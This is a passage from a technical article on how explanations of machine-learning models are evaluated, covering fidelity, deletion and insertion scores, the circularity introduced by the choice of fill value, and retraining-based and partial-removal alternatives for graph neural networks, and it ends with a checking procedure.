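Suppose a model gives a molecule a 0.9 probability of being toxic. The probability falls to 0.3 without the atoms in the explanation, and to 0.8 with only those atoms. Then $\text{Fid}_+$ is 0.6 and $\text{Fid}_-$ is 0.1. A good explanation has a high $\text{Fid}_+$ and a low $\text{Fid}_-$. An explanation that includes every input gets a perfect $\text{Fid}_-$ of zero, so only explanations of similar size can be compared fairly.

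Deletion and insertion curves use a whole ranking instead of one set. If $\pi_1,\pi_2,\dots,\pi_d$ lists the inputs from most to least important, the scores are

$$\text{Deletion}=\sum_{i=1}^{d}v\bigl(D\setminus\{\pi_1,\dots,\pi_i\}\bigr),\qquad \text{Insertion}=\sum_{i=1}^{d}v\bigl(\{\pi_1,\dots,\pi_i\}\bigr).$$

A low deletion score means the model's output falls quickly as we remove the top-ranked inputs, and a high insertion score means the output recovers quickly as we add them back to an empty input.

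All four formulas use $v(S)$, so the test needs a replacement rule just as the explainer does. If both replace pruned inputs with zeros, an explainer can score well by predicting the effect of zeros.

### The test repeats the explainer's assumption

In the earlier example, the two oven thermometers agree and the model predicts "no alarm". An explainer that uses scaled zeros attributes this prediction to the second thermometer, because replacing its reading with a scaled zero would trigger an alarm. A fidelity test with scaled zeros makes the same substitution, so it gives this explanation a $\text{Fid}_+$ of 1, the highest possible score. With conditional replacement, the score would be about 0.001.

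For a linear model one can prove that the test favours its own fill. Let $f(x)=b+\sum_iw_ix_i$. Zero-filling input $i$ lowers the output by $w_ix_i$. The first input to go stays out for all $d$ steps, the second for $d-1$, and so on, which gives

$$\text{Deletion}=d\,f(x)-\sum_{j=1}^{d}(d-j+1)\,w_{\pi_j}x_{\pi_j}.$$

The score is lowest when the largest products have the largest multipliers, so the best ranking orders the inputs by weight times input. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, prove this and show that gradient times input, integrated gradients, Occlusion and RISE produce that ranking for a linear model.

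The same proof works for any fixed baseline $b_i$ if we replace $w_ix_i$ with $w_i(x_i-b_i)$, which is the Shapley value for that baseline. An explainer that uses the same fixed baseline as the test therefore gets the best possible score.

Picard and colleagues then replace the zeros with a different disturbance, adding random noise between 0 and 1 to each removed input. The noise averages ½, so it changes the output by $w_i/2$ on average, whatever the input's value was. The weights alone now determine the best ranking, which favours saliency, a method that uses only the slope of the model. (By the formula, the smallest weight should go first, since adding positive noise to an input with a large positive weight raises the output. Picard and colleagues state the opposite order.)

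A small model shows all three cases. Suppose the score is 0.2 × age + 2 × late payments. A person aged 50 with three late payments scores 16. The average age is 40, and the average number of late payments is one.

| Ranking | Deletion with raw zeros | Deletion with scaled zeros | Deletion with added noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age first | 6 | 24 | 33.2 |
| Late payments first | 10 | 22 | 34.1 |

An explainer that replaces pruned inputs with raw zeros gives age 10 points and late payments 6, and it wins when the test also uses raw zeros. One that uses zeros on the standardised scale gives them 2 and 4, and it wins when the test uses those zeros instead. We therefore can't use these results to decide which zero is worth comparing against.

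Standardisation doesn't remove the problem when the model is nonlinear. Suppose a health score is $-z_1^2-z_2^2$, where $z_1$ and $z_2$ are independent standardised measurements, and a patient has $z_1=0$ and $z_2=1$. If we replace inputs with zero, only $z_2$ gets credit, and testing the explanation with zeros supports this result because only replacing $z_2$ changes the output. If we instead replace inputs with draws from their marginal distributions, only $z_1$ gets credit, and a test that uses the same draws supports that result too.

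A benchmark can apply one fill to many comparisons at once. In *BEExAI*, Sithakoul, Meftah and Feutry (2024) compare explanation methods on about 50 tables and fill with zeros in every test that removes features. They justify this by saying that zeros tend to bring a neural network's output close to zero. However, half of their comparison concerns XGBoost, a tree-based method to which this reason doesn't apply. They also call for research into how the baseline affects such scores.

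### Eleven fills for the same photographs

Picard and colleagues measured the effect on real networks. They produced 14,000 explanations for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and scored them with 11 fills, including zero, the average colour, random noise and shuffled pixels. The ranking of explanation methods by deletion score changed so much between fills that a researcher could pick a fill to favour a preferred method. Results were similarly unstable for a vision transformer.

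The insertion ranking was much steadier for ResNet-50, but that isn't evidence that it was right. Insertion starts from an image made entirely of fill. Picard and colleagues measured how unusual each image was for the network by its distance from the nearest training image in the network's internal representation. About 80% of the insertion score came from images far from the training data, whereas most of the deletion score came from images close to it. Insertion therefore mainly measures how quickly an explanation brings the image closer to the training data.

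In a test of 12 explanation methods with 10 fills, subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score still gave a ranking that depended on the fill. Other researchers had proposed this difference as a more consistent measure.

Picard and colleagues want a fill to remove information and to keep the image close to the training data. They measured information removal by how far the network's raw class scores shrank. Among the standard fills, those that removed more information also produced images less like the training data, and none did well on both criteria. ResNet-50 even classified some images made only of fill with high confidence.

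Filling the gap with a realistic reconstruction has a different flaw. Suppose a network recognises a husky by the snow behind it. If the test removes the snow and a generative model restores it from the rest of the picture, the prediction stays the same and the snow seems unimportant. Conditional replacement can cause the same problem in a table, where a pruned thermometer reading is replaced with almost the same value if a second thermometer's reading is kept.

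Their own fill is an image optimised to make every input to the network's last layer zero. It looks different for each of the nine networks they tried, and it gave a better trade-off than the standard fills. That advantage is partly built in, because they measured information removal by the size of the class scores, and scores computed from zeros contain only the last layer's constants. A better trade-off also doesn't establish that the resulting ranking of explanations is correct.

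### What SubgraphX's lead could mean

Yuan and colleagues report fidelity scores for 50 molecules from the BBBP dataset, with about 25 atoms each. SubgraphX scored 0.55, compared with 0.19 for GNNExplainer and 0.18 for PGExplainer. It was also slower, taking 78 seconds per molecule, compared with 16 for GNNExplainer and 0.02 for PGExplainer, which first needed six minutes of training. In broader tests at similar explanation sizes, SubgraphX did best in five of six experiments and slightly worse than PGExplainer in the sixth.

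What these figures mean depends on how the test removed the atoms. The main text says only that fidelity "removes the important structures from the input graphs", which could mean zeroing the atoms' features, deleting the atoms or cutting their bonds.

If the test zeroed the features, it was close to a test of SubgraphX's own objective. SubgraphX looks for the subgraph that lowers the predicted probability most when its features are set to zero, averaged over coalitions of the surrounding nodes. $\text{Fid}_+$ with zeros is the same drop in probability for the coalition that contains every other node. GNNExplainer and PGExplainer don't optimise this drop, so SubgraphX would have an advantage even if all three methods explained the model equally well.

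Deletion would make the test more independent, but it could give quite different scores. In the three-node averaging example, zero-filling B lowers A's state by 0.67, while deleting B doesn't change it. A threefold lead on real molecules is large and may well survive a change of fill, but the figures alone can't show that it would.

### Retraining on what is left

Retraining the network on inputs with features removed can stop it from reacting to such inputs as unfamiliar. ROAR ("remove and retrain"), which Hooker and colleagues introduced for image networks in 2018, replaces the features that an explanation ranks highest with a fill value in the training and test data, trains the model again and measures how much accuracy it loses. Because the fill appears thousands of times in the new training data, a large loss should mean that the removed features carried information that the remaining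 ones do not.

Amara, El-Assady and Ying (2023) adapt this to graphs in *GInX-Eval*. They remove from every graph the top 10% of the links that an explainer names, then the top 20%, and so on. At each level they fine-tune the original network on the reduced training graphs. The GInX score is 1 minus the accuracy on the reduced test graphs, so a high score means that the removed links were informative. A second score, EdgeRank, adds up the increases in the GInX score from level to level and gives more weight to the early ones, which shows whether an explainer put the most informative links first.

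The test used synthetic graphs that contain either house-shaped or grid-shaped motifs. It compared three artificial explainers: one that selects the true motif, one that selects links at random, and one that selects everything except the motif. Without fine-tuning, accuracy fell for all three, so the results didn't distinguish a perfect explanation from the worst possible one. With fine-tuning, removing the motif made accuracy fall sharply once 10% of the links were gone, while removing the irrelevant links did not reduce it.

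Ordinary fidelity scores did badly in the same study. Random explanations scored highest on the BA-2Motifs graphs, and the deliberately wrong explainer scored highest on graphs made from handwritten zeros and ones. The top three methods also changed on five of the six datasets depending on whether the test deleted links or gave them a weight of zero.

The comparison of zero weights with deletion is directly relevant to zero-padding. On the MUTAG molecules, a fine-tuned network lost about 10% of its accuracy when 90% of the links, taken in the order of the true explanation, were given a weight of zero. The loss was larger when those links were deleted, although the paper gives it as 0.18 in one passage and 28% in another. Amara and colleagues conclude that a network can still learn from links with zero weight. In one of their two architectures, the link's weight is added to the message, so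 a weight of zero doesn't make the message zero.

The graph can also reveal which features the test removed. Suppose an explainer selects feature A in every positive case and feature B in every negative one, and the test sets the selected feature's scaled value to zero. Exact zeros are rare in real measurements, so a retrained model can infer the class from which column contains a zero. Accuracy then stays high, so the explainer gets a poor score however well it chose the features.

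A deeper objection is that retraining produces a different model. Suppose two standardised features have a correlation of 0.9, and a model outputs the first and ignores the second. An explanation that names the first feature is correct. If we remove that feature and retrain, the new model will use the second one and still account for 81% of the variation in the output. The test will show a modest loss, although the original model would have lost the only feature it used. Retraining measures whether the remaining inputs can substitute for the removed ones, which is useful for choosing features but doesn't show what the original model used.

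Redundancy of this kind may explain why, on every real-graph dataset except Benzene, removing random links did about as much damage as removing the true explanation. Amara and colleagues also found, contrary to earlier studies, that gradient-based methods and Occlusion did no better than random. This is weaker evidence against those methods if the true explanation often does no better than random either.

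The procedure is also slow. It requires five fine-tuning runs at each of ten levels, and each run takes between 24 and 291 seconds, so testing one explainer on one network takes between 20 minutes and four hours. Amara and colleagues recommend it for validating other measures, not for routine use.

### Removing only a little at a time

Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*, rule out retraining because the evaluator often has access only to the finished model. Instead, they make the altered graphs more like the ones the model was trained on. For $\text{Fid}_+$, they remove each link of the explanation with a probability of 10%. For $\text{Fid}_-$, they keep the whole explanation and keep each of the other links with a probability of 90%. They repeat this 50 times and average the results. Setting the two probabilities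 to 100% and 0% respectively gives the ordinary scores.

The method was tested on each graph's true explanation after damaging it by known amounts, removing up to 90% of its links and adding up to 90% of the graph's other links. A sound score should get worse as the damage increases, so the ideal rank correlation between score and damage is −1 for $\text{Fid}_+$ and +1 for $\text{Fid}_-$. The table shows these correlations for some of the networks and datasets.

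| Network and dataset | $\text{Fid}_+$, ordinary | $\text{Fid}_+$, partial | $\text{Fid}_-$, ordinary | $\text{Fid}_-$, partial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, Tree-Cycles | 0.23 | −0.99 | −0.21 | 0.99 |
| GCN, MUTAG | −0.19 | −1.00 | −0.28 | 1.00 |
| GIN, MUTAG | −1.00 | −1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| GIN, Tree-Grid | 1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 | −0.99 |

In seven of the eight combinations Zheng and colleagues tested, partial removal ranked the explanations almost perfectly. In the eighth, the GIN on Tree-Grid, it ranked them almost exactly backwards, and so did the ordinary scores. They suspect that the GIN generalises poorly on this task. If so, the network may not rely on the grid motif at all, and the supposedly true explanation would be the wrong standard for it.

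The near-perfect correlations in the table show that the scores detect missing links, but give little evidence on whether they detect superfluous ones. Partial removal, like ordinary fidelity, does not account for the size of an explanation, so Zheng and colleagues calculated each correlation with the share of added links held fixed.

Removing links at random can also make small explanations look unimportant. A nitro group, the usual ground-truth explanation in MUTAG, has two links. If each link is removed independently with a probability of 10%, both remain in 81% of the samples and both disappear in only 1%. If a network needs just one of the two to recognise the group, its output would hardly change.

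The same idea applies to tables. Pruning a random few of the named features in each run, rather than all of them at once, keeps the input closer to the training data. The pruned features still need a fill value, so this reduces the circularity but doesn't eliminate it.

### Training a new model on the explanation

Zhang, Betala and Agarwal (2026), in *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, judge explanations without removing any of the input. They argue that an explanation that identifies the real causes of a label should help a model perform better on new kinds of data. They train a new network with a penalty for responding to nodes outside the explanation. The Explanation-Generalization Score (EGS) is the percentage by which this network outperforms an ordinary one on data that differ from the training set.

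To create such differences, they sorted graphs by a property such as molecular weight and divided them into four groups. They trained on one group and tested on the other three. In total, they trained 11,200 models across two synthetic and two molecular datasets, four kinds of network and eight explainers.

True explanations improved the accuracy of one architecture, a graph attention network, in every reported comparison, by between 0.01% and 10.6%. Another architecture did worse with the true explanation than without it in two groups of one molecular dataset. On MUTAG, most explainers produced gains, but much smaller ones than the true explanation did.

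On the synthetic graphs with triangles, many explainers scored exactly zero. The method first condenses an explainer's output into one typical pattern, then marks every occurrence of it. Here the pattern often shrank to a chain of three nodes, which occurs almost everywhere. Every node then counted as important, so the penalty had no effect and the new network was just an ordinary network. These zeros are due more to the condensing step than to the explanations.

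The reported score is also biased upwards because it is the highest of the three gains on the other groups. Even if an explanation had no effect and the three gains were independent noise, their maximum would average about 0.85 standard deviations above zero.

The main objection is that Zhang and colleagues measure whether an explanation matches the causes of the label, whereas someone auditing a model wants to know whether the explanation matches the model. Suppose a network recognises toxic molecules by an irrelevant fragment that happens to be common in the training data. An explainer that reveals this has described the network correctly, but a new network trained on that fragment would generalise badly, so the explainer would get a low EGS.

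### A procedure for checking an explanation

None of these repairs replaces a comparison across fills for the original model. The following steps need no retraining.

1. Explain the same cases with at least two replacements, for instance scaled zeros and marginal replacement. Use the same cases, the same model output and the same grouping of columns for both. For graphs, compare zero-filling with deletion.
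2. Compare the rankings, for example by counting how many of the top five inputs they share, and check whether any of the shared inputs change sign. If the explainer samples at random, run it twice with the same replacement to see how much disagreement comes from sampling alone.
3. Calculate $\text{Fid}_+$ and $\text{Fid}_-$ for explanations of equal size, with a replacement that neither explainer used. After comparing scaled zeros with marginal replacement, one could use conditional replacement or values from a similar real case. A test with marginal replacement would favour the second explainer for the reason given above.
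4. Score a random ranking and the reversed ranking in the same way. If they do as well as the explanation, the test can't distinguish good explanations from bad ones for this model.
5. Report the scaler and the data that supplied its means, the fill value in the original units, and the prediction on the all-zero input.

If the replacements in step 1 lead to different rankings and the third one doesn't resolve the difference, both rankings belong in the results, along with an explanation of what each compares. For the patient with $z_1=0$ and $z_2=1$, one ranking describes how the patient's score differs from that of a patient with average measurements, and the other describes how it differs from the average score across patients.

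For the loan model, the entry for step 5 might read: "We standardised debts with the mean and standard deviation of the training applicants, and set pruned debts to the training mean in euros. The model predicts a default probability of 0.12 for the all-zero input, compared with an average of 0.28 and a rejection threshold of 0.50."
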